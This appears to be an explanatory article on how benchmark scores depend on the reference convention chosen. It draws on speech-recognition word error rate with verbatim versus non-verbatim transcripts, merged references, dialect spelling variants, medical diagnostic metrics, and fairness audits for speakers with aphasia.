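# Benchmark scores when the gold standard is a professional convention

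## What a benchmark score compares, and when its reference is a convention

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare systems by a number. Its makers collect material, such as recordings, X-ray images or exam questions, and run a system on it. They then compare the system's output with a reference, the answer they treat as correct. A formula called the metric turns this comparison into a score. Depending on the field, people also call the reference the gold standard, the ground truth or, in medicine, the reference standard.

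A benchmark score is meant to indicate a wider quality, such as skill at transcription or mathematics, beyond performance on the particular recordings or exam questions used. Testing theory calls this quality the construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, recording each one's intended construct, task, scoring method and the claims its makers based on the results. One example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer, and the metric counts exact matches with the reference. The reference causes little trouble here because two teachers who get different totals for the same problem will look for the mistake.

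Professionals produce transcripts, diagnoses and corrected essays by following the rules of their trade, and many trades have more than one set of rules. A convention, in this sense, is a rule-governed practice for producing references in a profession that also accepts other practices. When the makers of a benchmark adopt one convention, they also decide what counts as an error, and the usual metrics make little allowance for answers that follow another convention. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. They also found that 78.2% of the papers defined their construct, and that 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas, with many possible meanings or no clear one.

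### One sentence, two transcripts

Speech recognition shows the problem most plainly, because its main metric is simple arithmetic. Word error rate (WER) counts the words that a system substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

The scoring software lines up the output with the reference and looks for the fewest edits that would make them match. Speechmatics, a speech recognition company, tells testers in its guide *Accuracy benchmarking* that they need a "perfect" human transcript to compare against.

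A transcriber can write down "um i i was going to to the bank" in two styles. A verbatim transcript keeps the disfluencies common in ordinary talk, such as fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-repairs. A non-verbatim transcript omits them and is lightly edited for readability. The transcription company Rev sells both. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) quote Rev's instruction to verbatim transcribers to write "exactly what you hear", including stutters and interjections. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) calls both styles valid and warns that comparing them directly would show several "errors" even between human transcripts.

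The bank sentence has nine words in its verbatim form and six in its non-verbatim form. Two systems that each reproduce one of the forms to the letter get these scores:

| System's output | WER against the verbatim reference | WER against the non-verbatim reference |
|---|---|---|
| um i i was going to to the bank | 0% | 50% (3 insertions, 6 words) |
| i was going to the bank | 33% (3 deletions, 9 words) | 0% |

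Neither output contains a mistake, since each is what a competent transcriber would have typed under one of the two styles. The 33% and 50% figures come entirely from comparing each output with a reference in the other style. They differ only because the same three words are counted against a nine-word reference in one case and a six-word reference in the other.

A third system outputs "i was going to the band". It gets the noun wrong, and the noun is most of what the speaker wanted to convey. Its error rate against the non-verbatim reference is 17%, one substitution in six words, so it beats the flawless verbatim transcript, which scores 50%. Against the verbatim reference, the third system scores 44% and the same transcript scores 0%. A buyer who saw only the ranking could not tell that it depended on a choice of house style.

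Speech researchers routinely handle milder cases with normalisation, which uses automatic rules to remove differences in spelling, number format or fillers before scoring. Speechmatics gives an example with two written versions of the same words, about a doctor from the US who likes a £5 meal deal. Before normalisation, the differences between them produce a WER of 41%. Normalisation reduces this to 8%, and the remaining error comes from "U.S.", which the rules split into two letters.

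The rules can also create errors. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, examined the normaliser that OpenAI published with its Whisper speech model and that much of the field has borrowed. They gave it pairs of transcripts that any reader would call identical. "It's twelve twenty-five" against "It's 12:25" produced a WER of 66%. "One hundred, two, one, one" against "100, 2, 1, 1" produced 400%, because the rules fused the reference into a single number, 10211, and WER can exceed 100% when a system inserts more words than the reference contains. The Whisper rules do not convert numbers in languages other than English, and Kacprzak and Fraś found that this omission could shift WER by more than two percentage points.

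Disfluencies are harder to normalise away than digits. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of speech recognition systems. Some of the ranking's datasets keep disfluencies in their references and others do not, and some of the ranked systems delete them on purpose. The organisers therefore convert numbers, standardise spelling and remove filler words before computing scores. Those rules remove "um" from the bank sentence but leave "i i" and "to to". The mismatched scores fall from 33% to 25% and from 50% to 33%, but they are still wrong. A rule that deleted every doubled word would correct this sentence but introduce an error into "he had had enough". McNamara and colleagues tried stricter cleaning rules on real podcasts, and a good part of the difference remained.

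### What agreement between experts can show

Benchmark makers usually defend their reference by showing that experts agree on it. Agreement is evidence of reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score supports what someone uses it to claim about the construct. The main professional guidelines for test-makers are *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from the American Educational Research Association and two other associations. The *Standards* ties validity to a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use, and rejects the bare phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect.

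Because a reference's suitability depends on its use, annotators can agree perfectly on one that doesn't suit a particular user. Two transcribers with the same verbatim training might produce identical transcripts of a meeting, including every "um". A benchmark that uses those transcripts as the reference will still mislead a customer who wants readable minutes, because it will reward systems for keeping what the customer would delete.

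Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that this confusion is widespread in annotation, the work of attaching labels or other reference answers to data. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They point out that annotators may agree because they all misread the concept in the same way. Several interviewees knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but still aimed for it because they expected outsiders to judge their data by it. Ten interviews with researchers in North America cannot establish how common this attitude is, but the point that annotators can agree and still be wrong does not depend on the interviews.

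A careful labelling procedure can make it harder to see that the reference is a convention. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which senior experts first write editorial standards for judging the answers of AI models. A largely separate pool of specialists, such as tenured scholars and journalists with decades on one beat, then labels answers by applying those standards consistently, without changing their content. When the specialists disagree, a senior expert settles the item, and patterns of disagreement lead to changes in the labelling protocol. These steps should raise agreement by specifying one convention more precisely. But agreement within the pool doesn't show whether another newsroom or history department would have written the same standards.

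Medical journals' rules have a similar gap. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, compares the reporting guidelines for such studies. Five of them call for researchers to describe how they made the reference, why they chose that method, and how many annotators they used, with what qualifications. None calls for them to report whether the label came from anything independent of the test under study. A team can therefore comply fully while using a reference made by colleagues reading the same X-ray.

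### Mistakes, unclear material and conventions

When two references for the same material differ, someone may simply have made a mistake. If a transcriber types "bark" for "bank", anyone who listens again will agree that it is wrong, whichever transcript style they prefer. Such errors should be found and corrected, and they matter more as systems improve. In word sense disambiguation, the task of picking which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, the best models now get more than 90% of items right. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns that at this level label errors can destabilise a benchmark, and cites earlier work in which such errors changed the ranking.

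Sometimes the material does not contain the answer. When two people talk over each other on a bad telephone line, careful listeners can write down different words. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a written message containing a slur that the people it targets have reclaimed. Whether the message is hate speech depends on who wrote it, so the words alone are not enough to decide. More context may settle the matter. If none is available, the benchmark's makers can drop the item or record the doubt.

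The same work also considers a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". One annotator marking names might label Berlin as a place, because it is a city, while another might label it as an organisation, because the name here refers to a government. Both have understood the sentence, and neither rereading it nor seeing a longer extract would settle the label. They lack a rule, and either rule would be defensible. The same is true of the bank sentence. Conventions also differ from personal taste in a way that matters for repairs, because a trained transcriber can produce either version on request and an editor can check each one against its own style guide.

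Harvey and colleagues draw finer distinctions, separating five sources of trouble: annotators who do not follow instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, data that leave it open, judgments that rest on personal values, and annotators of the wrong kind for the task. Rival conventions mostly appear as instructions that leave the answer open. Once the makers of a benchmark write the missing instruction, the disagreement disappears from their data, though the profession still disagrees. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low agreement as annotator error. The managers rejected many people's work and did not pay them for it, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or data.

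Statistics can help tell these situations apart, up to a point. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic for whether a set of labels behaves as if the raters shared one truth or as if several valid interpretations coexisted, and uses the result to advise when to average the labels. The diagnostic uses only the collected labels, so if every rater trained in the same office, a convention will look just like a single truth.

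### Scores for yes-or-no judgments

In medicine, the output and the reference are often both a yes or a no. The share of right answers is a poor metric when illness is rare. The University of York's course notes, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, give the example of 100 patients of whom five are ill. A test that clears everybody is right 95% of the time but finds none of the ill patients. Medical researchers therefore report two figures. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it clears. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 1*, illustrate both with liver scans checked against biopsy, surgery or post-mortem findings. The scan flagged 231 of 258 patients with abnormal livers, a sensitivity of 90%, and cleared 54 of 86 with normal ones, a specificity of 63%.

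Many AI systems give each patient a risk score and let the hospital choose the score that triggers an alarm. Researchers often evaluate these systems using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* defines it as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

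Suppose a model gives five patients risk scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and an alarm sounds for scores of 0.5 or above. By one definition of the disease, the patients at 0.9 and 0.4 are ill. The alarm sounds for one of these two (sensitivity 50%) and stays silent for two of the three others (specificity 67%). The ill patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.83. If a second, equally official definition also counts the patient at 0.6 as ill, sensitivity rises to 67%, specificity to 100% and the AUROC to 1, even though the model's risk scores haven't changed.

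This dependence on the reference is well known in medicine. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, distinguishes comparison with a reference standard from comparison with some other method, and the choice determines which performance measures a manufacturer may put on the test's label. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) goes further, concluding that a "correct" diagnosis is one that coheres with a professional standard open to revision. It describes specialists who examine bone marrow as applying slightly different versions of a shared standard that nobody has fully written down. On this view, an accuracy of 94% against their labels is a real result, but it does not mean that the system matches clinical reality 94% of the time. The argument is strongest where a specialist's reading is the only reference available, and weaker for the liver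 scans, where surgeons and pathologists could look at the organ.

The same questions apply to podcasts, hospital records, medical images and learners' essays. Which conventions do the professionals follow, and whom does each one serve? When someone changed the reference, did the scores, the ranking of the systems or the gap between groups of people change? Which fixes have people tried, such as better normalisation, several references at once, a panel of experts or an independent test?

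## Podcasts and earnings calls: verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts

Most people who pay for a transcript want one that is easy to read, and Rev's customer guide, *What is Verbatim Transcription?*, describes non-verbatim as the most common type. Rev recommends verbatim for focus groups, research interviews, legal documents and direct quotation, where a hesitation can matter. Verbatim work takes longer, and Rev charges an extra $0.50 per minute of audio for it, according to Rev AI's *Billing*. CastingWords, a competitor, sells non-verbatim as its standard product and verbatim as an upgrade (*Do you transcribe verbatim?*). Happy Scribe's *Standard verbatim guidelines* list improving AI transcription models as one purpose of verbatim text.

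The non-verbatim version of one of Rev's examples reads, "I think we should go to the movies tonight because of the discount." In the verbatim version, the speaker opens with "And so, um, I guess", repeats "the", stutters on "movies", says "'cause" and laughs. The editor changed "'cause" to "because" and cut "I guess", which may have been a hedge rather than noise.

Verbatim transcribers also follow rules, which differ between companies. Under TranscribeMe's *Full Verbatim Style Guide*, they may write "hmm" but not "mm". They keep "gonna" because dictionaries list it, but restore the "g" that a speaker drops from "selling". They join a stutter to its word with hyphens, as in "m-m-movies", whereas Rev's example, "m- m- movies", also has spaces. Scoring software that splits text at spaces would count one word in TranscribeMe's version and three in Rev's.

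A single legal document can contain both styles. Under *Clean Verbatim*, a set of rules for transcribing depositions (sworn testimony given before a trial), transcribers type every "um" and false start from the witness. For everyone else, including the lawyers, they delete fillers, stutters and habitual openings such as "okay, so", and change "wanna" to "want to". A speech recognition system could match such a reference only if it distinguished the witness from the other speakers.

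### The same recordings in both styles

McNamara and colleagues, who work at Rev, obtained verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts for two sets of recordings. The first, Rev16, consists of 16 hours of American podcasts. Rev had already published verbatim transcripts of these, so the researchers got non-verbatim ones by sending the audio to the company's transcribers again with the default settings. The second is a random ten-hour sample of Earnings-22, a collection of earnings calls by companies from many countries. The podcasts have good sound, which limits disagreement about what people said, while the calls have telephone-quality sound and a wide range of accents.

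The researchers tested three open models from NVIDIA (Canary-1B, Parakeet-CTC-1.1B and Parakeet-TDT-1.1B) and two commercial services, one from OpenAI and one from Rev itself. Customers can switch Rev's service between verbatim and non-verbatim output, so it appears twice in the results. The table gives each system's WER in percent against each style and against a reference that merges the two.

| System | Podcasts: verbatim | Podcasts: non-verbatim | Podcasts: merged | Calls: verbatim | Calls: non-verbatim | Calls: merged |
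|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev, verbatim mode | 8.03 | 12.33 | 5.43 | 7.74 | 14.57 | 6.35 |
| Rev, non-verbatim mode | 12.47 | 7.06 | 5.24 | 14.06 | 5.37 | 5.29 |
| OpenAI | 11.21 | 9.62 | 5.45 | 13.11 | 6.41 | 4.50 |
| Parakeet-CTC | 12.02 | 12.90 | 7.25 | 14.70 | 12.22 | 9.62 |
| Parakeet-TDT | 12.90 | 13.91 | 9.08 | 14.94 | 12.16 | 9.76 |
| Canary | 13.19 | 13.87 | 9.00 | 14.83 | 8.26 | 15.69 |

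On the podcasts, switching from verbatim to non-verbatim references reverses the ranking of Rev's two modes and OpenAI's service. Against verbatim references, Rev's verbatim mode is first with 8.03%, OpenAI is second with 11.21%, and Rev's non-verbatim mode is third with 12.47%. Against non-verbatim references, Rev's non-verbatim mode is first with 7.06%, OpenAI is second with 9.62%, and Rev's verbatim mode is third with 12.33%. On the earnings calls, the same switch moves Rev's verbatim mode from first of all six rows to last.

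The same thing happens with other companies' products. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) scored 11 open models on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. They used verbatim references and what they call intended references, which leave out disfluencies. An NVIDIA CTC model came first against the verbatim references, with a WER of 17.2%, but fifth against the intended ones, with 27.4%. A newer version of Canary came first against the intended references, with 13.9%.

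Toyin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models work. Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words already transcribed, so they tend to smooth over a fragment that makes no sense in the sentence. A CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment and tends to keep the fragment. There are exceptions, such as one model of the first type that did better on the verbatim references, though it got more than 60% of words wrong on both kinds. A person who stutters would probably want the smoothed version when dictating an article, while a speech therapist looking for the sounds that cause trouble would want the verbatim one. The researchers reviewed conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found only one that scored systems on both.

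### Merging two transcripts into one reference

McNamara and colleagues' solution is to score each system against both transcripts at once. Their software first aligns the two transcripts word by word and combines them into a network called a finite-state transducer. The network has a single path where the transcripts agree and splits into two branches where they differ, one with the verbatim wording and one with the non-verbatim wording. Every route through the network counts as an acceptable transcript. The software then finds the route closest to the system's output and counts the errors against it.

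For the earlier bank sentence, the network could begin with a fork between "um i" and nothing, followed by the shared words "i was going to", a fork between a second "to" and nothing, and then "the bank". Both flawless transcripts now score 0%. The system that wrote "band", the only one to get a word wrong, scores 17% and now ranks last.

The software also records which transcript each stretch came from. The researchers use these labels to compute a second score, GOLD WER, which covers only the stretches where both transcripts have the same words. When two transcribers follow different rules and still type the same thing, the wording probably depends little on style. The researchers acknowledge that GOLD WER does not show whether a system gets the disfluencies right, which matters to developers who want good verbatim output.

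With merged references, the three podcast scores that had changed places all fall between 5.24% and 5.45%. Their GOLD WERs are even closer, from 4.29% to 4.43%. NVIDIA's models still trail at 7.25% to 9.08%, so style explains only part of the differences between systems. On the earnings calls, OpenAI's service overtakes both of Rev's modes, although Rev had won under each single style. Rev published this result even though it favored a competitor. Its speech science manager, del Rio (2024), wrote in *Reducing Evaluation Bias in Speech Recognition* that Rev had first looked about 20% better than OpenAI on average, but that OpenAI was about 15% better on the calls under the new method.

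Merging requires a second human transcript, which roughly doubles the cost of a reference. Cleaning rules would be cheaper, so the researchers tried those too, on OpenAI's podcast transcripts and the verbatim references:

| Cleaning, each step added to those above | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 11.21% |
| Remove "um", "uh" and variants | 10.39% |
| Apply the Whisper normaliser | 10.31% |
| Remove stutters and repeated words | 9.56% |
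| Remove "you know", "like" and "so" | 9.23% |
| Merged reference instead of cleaning | 5.45% |

All the rules together removed two points, about a third of what merging removed. Repetitions of three or more words survived the cleaning, as did crosstalk, which the verbatim transcribers had typed out and the system usually skipped. More rules could cover these cases, but cleaning also hides some real errors. Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, a set of scoring tools, point out that once a rule has stripped the fillers from both texts, the score can't show that a system invented a filler or dropped the same word where the speaker used it meaningfully.

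### How much the merged score proves

Part of the fall is guaranteed by arithmetic. Both original transcripts are routes through the network, and the scorer picks the best route. If R is the set of original transcripts and S is the larger set of all routes, then

lowest WER over S ≤ lowest WER over R ≤ WER against any single transcript in R.

Extra references, good or bad, can therefore only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the drop from 11.21% to 5.45% is weak evidence that the first figure was unfair to OpenAI. The differences between the systems' drops are more informative. On the podcasts, scores fell by 1.8 points for Rev's non-verbatim mode, 2.6 for its verbatim mode and 4.2 for OpenAI's service, measured from each system's better single-style score. OpenAI's larger drop is what one would expect if its output mixes the two styles, so that neither reference suits it.

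Canary's merged WER on the earnings calls seems to break the inequality, since at 15.69% it is higher than both of its single-style scores. The model produced a long stretch of invented text in one file, and the alignment software failed badly on it. The software takes shortcuts to save time, so it doesn't always find the best alignment. Without that file, Canary's merged WER is 6.71%.

A more serious worry is that the network accepts sentences that nobody wrote or checked. The researchers considered a version in which the path forks separately at every differing word. It gave lower error rates, but it would also have accepted "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess". They chose to group neighbouring differences into one fork, which prevents most such nonsense. A system can still mix styles across forks. In the bank sentence, it could keep "um i" and drop the second "to", and so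 match a route that follows neither style guide. That seems harmless, but nobody has measured how often harmful mixtures occur in these transcripts. McNamara and colleagues report that Karita, Sproat and Ishikawa did check this for Japanese, where writers can often choose between scripts for the same word, and that their raters found 95.4% of the accepted variants plausible.

The method also accepts human errors as correct. If one transcriber mishears a name and the other gets it right, a system that repeats the mishearing isn't penalized. With only two references, the software can't distinguish an error from a choice of style. McNamara and colleagues suggest that anyone who collects three or more references should settle differences between them by vote.

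Comparisons between systems are also less reliable because WER divides by the number of words in the reference, and each system can match a different route. On the podcasts, the route for Parakeet-CTC had 184,918 words and the one for OpenAI's service had 182,711, a difference of 1.2%. That difference would move OpenAI's 5.45% by about 0.07 points, which is small compared with the gap to Parakeet's 7.25% but larger than the 0.02 points between OpenAI and Rev's verbatim mode. The top three podcast scores are therefore too close to rank. For GOLD WER, the difference in length shrinks to 0.3%.

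Finally, Rev sells transcripts, and its transcribers made every reference. The researchers concede that this probably gives Rev's system a small advantage, since it was trained on the work of the same pool of people. OpenAI's system still won on the calls, and anyone can download the references and repeat the test. A larger limitation is that the network contains only the two styles that Rev sells, so a system trained on another company's house style might still lose points for following it.

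### How much of the error is style

Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), of nyra labs in Austria, have developed a speech recognition model that can switch styles, so they too have an interest in the problem. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, they had the language model GPT-4o edit the verbatim transcript instead of paying for a second one. GPT-4o deleted fillers and fragments and reduced each false start to its correction. Because both versions come from the same original transcript, mishearings can't cause differences between them, as they can in Rev's pairs. Scored against each other, the two versions differ by 3.7% WER on TED-LIUM, a collection of recorded talks, and by 12.1% on AMI, a collection of meetings. These figures reflect GPT-4o's editing, and a professional might have cut more or less.

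Whisper's word error rate (WER) on TED-LIUM ranged from 5.7% to 7.3%, depending only on the choice of reference. To separate differences in style from lost content, Wagner and colleagues introduce the content loss rate, the share of words in the intended reference that are missing from the system's output. For Whisper on TED-LIUM, it is 3.8% whichever reference is used to calculate WER. They subtract this rate from WER and call the remainder style. On AMI, the remainder makes up about 60% of Whisper's reported error.

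The content loss rate is useful, but the subtraction is less sound because it can count invented words as style. If a system transcribes the bank sentence as "i was going to the bank thank you for watching", the four invented words give it a WER of 67% against the six-word intended reference. Its content loss is zero because every reference word is there, so the formula counts the entire 67% as style. Wagner and colleagues recognize that extra words can be either kind, describing insertions as "retained disfluencies or hallucinations" when they define their metrics. Whisper sometimes invents text. Sedukhin and Kostin mention that it can get stuck repeating a phrase, and their tools count any run of more than four extra words as four.

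The content loss rate also has a different denominator from WER. It divides by the length of the intended reference, while WER against a verbatim reference divides by a longer one. For the output "i was going to the band", the WER against the nine-word reference is 44% and the content loss is 17%, so subtracting one from the other leaves 28% for style. Counting the three stylistic deletions in nine words directly gives 33%. Invented words inflate the style share and the different denominators can shrink it, so 60% is a rough estimate. Separating the extra words into fillers, repetitions and inventions would give a better one.

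The same work helps explain why OpenAI's service fell between Rev's two modes. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts in no consistent style. Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a Whisper model on different mixtures of verbatim and intended transcripts. When the verbatim share was between 15% and 85%, the copies transcribed some disfluencies and omitted others, and users couldn't control which. Tagging each training example with its style made the behaviour consistent and let users request a style. On English test recordings, the fine-tuned model scored 9.4% against intended references with the tags and 18.8% without them. If a system accepts such requests, testers can ask for the style they need and score the output against a reference in that style, without merging anything.

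### Languages without a standard spelling

Speech researchers first used several reference transcripts because of spelling. They took the idea from machine translation, where one sentence has many good translations. Dialectal Arabic has no official spelling. *Multi-Reference WER for Evaluating ASR for Languages with No Orthographic Rules* (Ali, Magdy and colleagues, 2015) lists four ways to write "he was not" in Egyptian Arabic, one of them as two words, and five ways to write "in the morning".

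Workers recruited through an online platform produced five transcripts for each of 2,087 short Egyptian clips. Only 2.2% of the transcripts matched exactly when compared in pairs. The scoring then accepted a system's word if any of the five transcribers had written it that way in that position, and did not penalize a missing word if any transcriber had left it out. The average WER was 71.4% against one transcript, 53.4% with two, 46.4% with three, 42.3% with four and 39.7% with all five. It was still falling at the fifth transcript, so neither 71.4% nor 39.7% is the true error rate.

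The researchers anticipated the objection that their scoring allowed cherry-picking, so they repeated the count, requiring more than one of the five transcribers to support a word. The error rate was 50.7% when at least two had to support it and 61.6% when at least three did. Both are below 71.4%, so a good part of the improvement remains.

Spelling may not explain all of the disagreement. For a 2017 competition described in *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild*, Ali, Vogel and Renals had four people transcribe Egyptian YouTube videos and let them spell as they thought right. These transcripts differed from each other by about 17% on average, or 13% after the organisers standardised three letters that people often confuse. The median difference in the 2015 data was 59%. The recordings were not the same, but the contrast suggests that hasty work by the online workers added to the 2015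 figure.

In the competition, combining all four reference transcripts lowered the best team's error rate from 37.5%, the average across the individual transcripts, to 29.3%. The overall ranking stayed consistent, though a few places changed within genres. On comedy videos, Johns Hopkins University's system was slightly behind one rival by the average score but ahead by the combined score. Spelling choices seem to have raised every team's error rate by roughly the same amount, whereas the choice of transcript style helped one of Rev's modes and hurt the other.

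Collecting five transcripts is expensive, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. *WERd* (2017) takes spelling variants of Arabic words from social media and applies them to a single transcript. In one comparison, this reduced the error rate from 46.2% to 34.3%, while using five human references reduced it to 25.3%. *Sada-ASR* (2026), which presents a recogniser for Arabic dialects, still warns that a single reference penalises valid spellings.

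Language models can now propose the variants. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to list every acceptable spelling, word division and number format for transcripts in 22 languages. Sixty-one native speakers then corrected the lists, which took 1.2 minutes per clip, half as long as transcribing it from scratch. Under the new scoring, Gemini's average deficit against the researchers' own version of Canary shrank from 18.1 points to 11.5, and in Tamil from 17.4 to 4.3. Microsoft's system, which proposed no variants, showed a similar trend, which suggests that Gemini's gains did not come only from lists that favour its own spelling habits.

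Sedukhin and Kostin let annotators write the alternatives into the reference. An annotator can list several options for a word, mark a filler or repetition as optional, or insert a wildcard where the audio is too unclear to judge. The wildcard matches anything, so heavy use would hide errors in the hardest passages. This approach has an advantage over an automatic rule because someone has listened to each case.

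They used this notation to check whether training on a dataset really improves a model. They fine-tuned Whisper models on a collection of Russian voice messages, then relabelled 500 clips from its test set. By a certain stage of training, the medium-sized model's WER appeared to have improved by about three percentage points against the original labels, even after normalisation, but it had not improved at all against the new ones. The model had learned the spelling habits of that dataset's transcribers, including their preferred spelling of a common swear word.

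## Speakers with aphasia: the convention changes the gap between groups

To check whether speech recognition works equally well for two groups of people, auditors run a system on recordings from both and subtract one group's word error rate from the other's. If one group's speech contains many more disfluencies, as the speech of people with aphasia does, the difference depends on whether the reference transcript keeps them.

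Aphasia is a language disorder, caused by brain damage, that can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. *SONIVA database* (Sanguedolce, Price and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of stroke survivors have it. Head injuries, brain tumours and infections can also cause it, according to NIDCD, the US research institute for communication disorders. People with aphasia may struggle to find a word, use a related word in its place, get its sounds wrong or produce a word that doesn't exist. Clinicians broadly divide them into fluent speakers, who produce whole sentences with wrong words or sounds, and non-fluent speakers, who struggle to get words out and use short sentences.

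### Why clinicians keep the disfluencies

A speech therapist reads a transcript to find out what has gone wrong with someone's language and whether it is improving, so the therapist looks for pauses, fragments and wrong words. Sanguedolce and colleagues' transcribers had training in speech and language therapy and followed CHAT, a set of transcription codes common in clinical research. In CHAT, "(.)" marks a pause of up to two seconds, "(..)" one of up to five and "(...)" one of up to ten. For longer pauses, the transcriber writes the number of seconds. Other codes mark invented words and errors of meaning, sound and grammatical form. Software then turns the coded transcript into measures such as words per minute and the percentage of disfluencies, most of which would be worthless if the transcriber tidied the text first.

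*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speaker with aphasia who began a sentence with "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um, ball" and took 15 words, counting fragments, to finish it. The most heavily cleaned version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", has eight words. A system that transcribed all 15 words perfectly would have a WER of 88% against the cleaned version, because the seven extra words would count as insertions. If someone without aphasia had said the cleaned sentence with a single "um", a perfect verbatim transcript would have a WER of only 13% under the same rule.

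### Three references for the same recordings

*Beyond Single Ground Truth* (Choi, Teleki and colleagues, May 2026) measured this effect in just under nine hours of recordings of 59 speakers. Twenty-nine were controls without aphasia, 18 had fluent aphasia and 12 had non-fluent aphasia. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, which *The curious case of the Cat Rescue* describes as the largest collection of discourse by people with aphasia.

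Rev's transcribers wrote verbatim, non-verbatim and legal references for the recordings. The legal style keeps hedges such as "I think", which can matter as evidence, but lets the transcriber repair a false start within a word, so "I was go– going" becomes "I was going". Even this style differs from the deposition rules described earlier, which keep every false start by a witness.

The researchers tested seven system configurations. Five were modes of Rev's service, two from version 2 of its model and three from version 3. The other two were Whisper and CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper trained to keep disfluencies for clinical use. The table gives WERs in percent for the two version 2 modes, with the gap in percentage points.

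| Mode of Rev AI v2 | Reference | Controls | Fluent aphasia | Non-fluent aphasia | Gap, non-fluent minus controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Verbatim | 4.03 | 14.95 | 17.53 | 13.50 |
| Verbatim | Non-verbatim | 8.76 | 26.06 | 30.44 | 21.68 |
| Non-verbatim | Verbatim | 8.26 | 22.74 | 28.10 | 19.84 |
| Non-verbatim | Non-verbatim | 4.58 | 13.70 | 15.30 | 10.72 |

An auditor using verbatim references would conclude that the verbatim mode is fairer, because the gap between groups is 13.50 points in that mode and 19.84 in the non-verbatim mode. With non-verbatim references, the auditor would conclude that the non-verbatim mode is fairer, with a gap of 10.72 points against 21.68 for the verbatim mode. The non-verbatim mode also has the smaller gap with legal references, at 11.27 points against 13.89.

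Across all speakers, changing the reference from verbatim to non-verbatim raised the verbatim mode's insertions from 2.18% to 12.26%, while its deletions and substitutions fell slightly. This confirms the cause, because the extra errors are words that the system included and the non-verbatim transcribers left out. But a gap remains under every reference, and even in the most favourable combination, Rev's system makes more than three times as many errors on non-fluent speakers as on controls.

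### The charge of epistemic injustice

Choi and colleagues call enforcing a single convention as the ground truth "reference monism" and argue that it is an epistemic injustice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers. In one form, testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less than they should. In the other, hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts that some of its members need to make sense of their experience. Fricker's main example is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women had no shared name for it.

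Aphasia doesn't quite fit that example, because therapists already have concepts for describing aphasic speech, and CHAT includes many of them. Choi and colleagues therefore draw on two later philosophers. Trystan Goetze described groups that understand their own experience but can't convey it to outsiders who lack the concepts. Gaile Pohlhaus described dominant groups that refuse to take up concepts others have already worked out. Choi and colleagues say that Pohlhaus's description fits benchmark makers, who could adopt the clinical conventions but still score against clean text alone, and so treat meaningful features of aphasic speech as mistakes.

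They don't accept every possible transcript as a reference. A convention is legitimate, in their account, if it meets three conditions:

- **Institutional recognition:** a professional guideline, annotation manual or domain standard sets it out.
- **Purposive coherence:** it serves an identifiable purpose that justifies its choices. Deleting every third word would fail this condition.
- **Non-adversariality:** nobody designed it after the fact to make a particular system look better or worse.

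The first condition fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because a convention that people with aphasia worked out among themselves would not count until some institution had written it down. Choi and colleagues recognise the problem and say that a fully just evaluation would add conventions developed by or with the speakers.

The second condition is loose because it only requires a convention to serve a purpose somewhere. Legal-style transcripts count as legitimate references for recordings of people describing a picture or retelling a story to a researcher, even though the transcripts won't be used in court. The experiment also uses Rev's verbatim style instead of CHAT, even though CHAT is the researchers' leading example of a convention suited to aphasia and AphasiaBank's existing transcripts use it.

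### Epistemic Injustice Distance

To measure the cost of reference monism, Choi and colleagues define the Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID) of a group of speakers g:

EID(g) = average over x in g of [ WER(h(x), r\*(x)) − min over p in P of WER(h(x), r_p(x)) ]

Here x is one utterance, h(x) is the system's transcript of it, and r\*(x) is the reference that the benchmark enforces. P is the set of legitimate conventions, and r_p(x) is the reference written under convention p. EID is the error rate against the enforced reference minus the lowest error rate against any legitimate reference. It can't be negative, because the enforced convention is in P.

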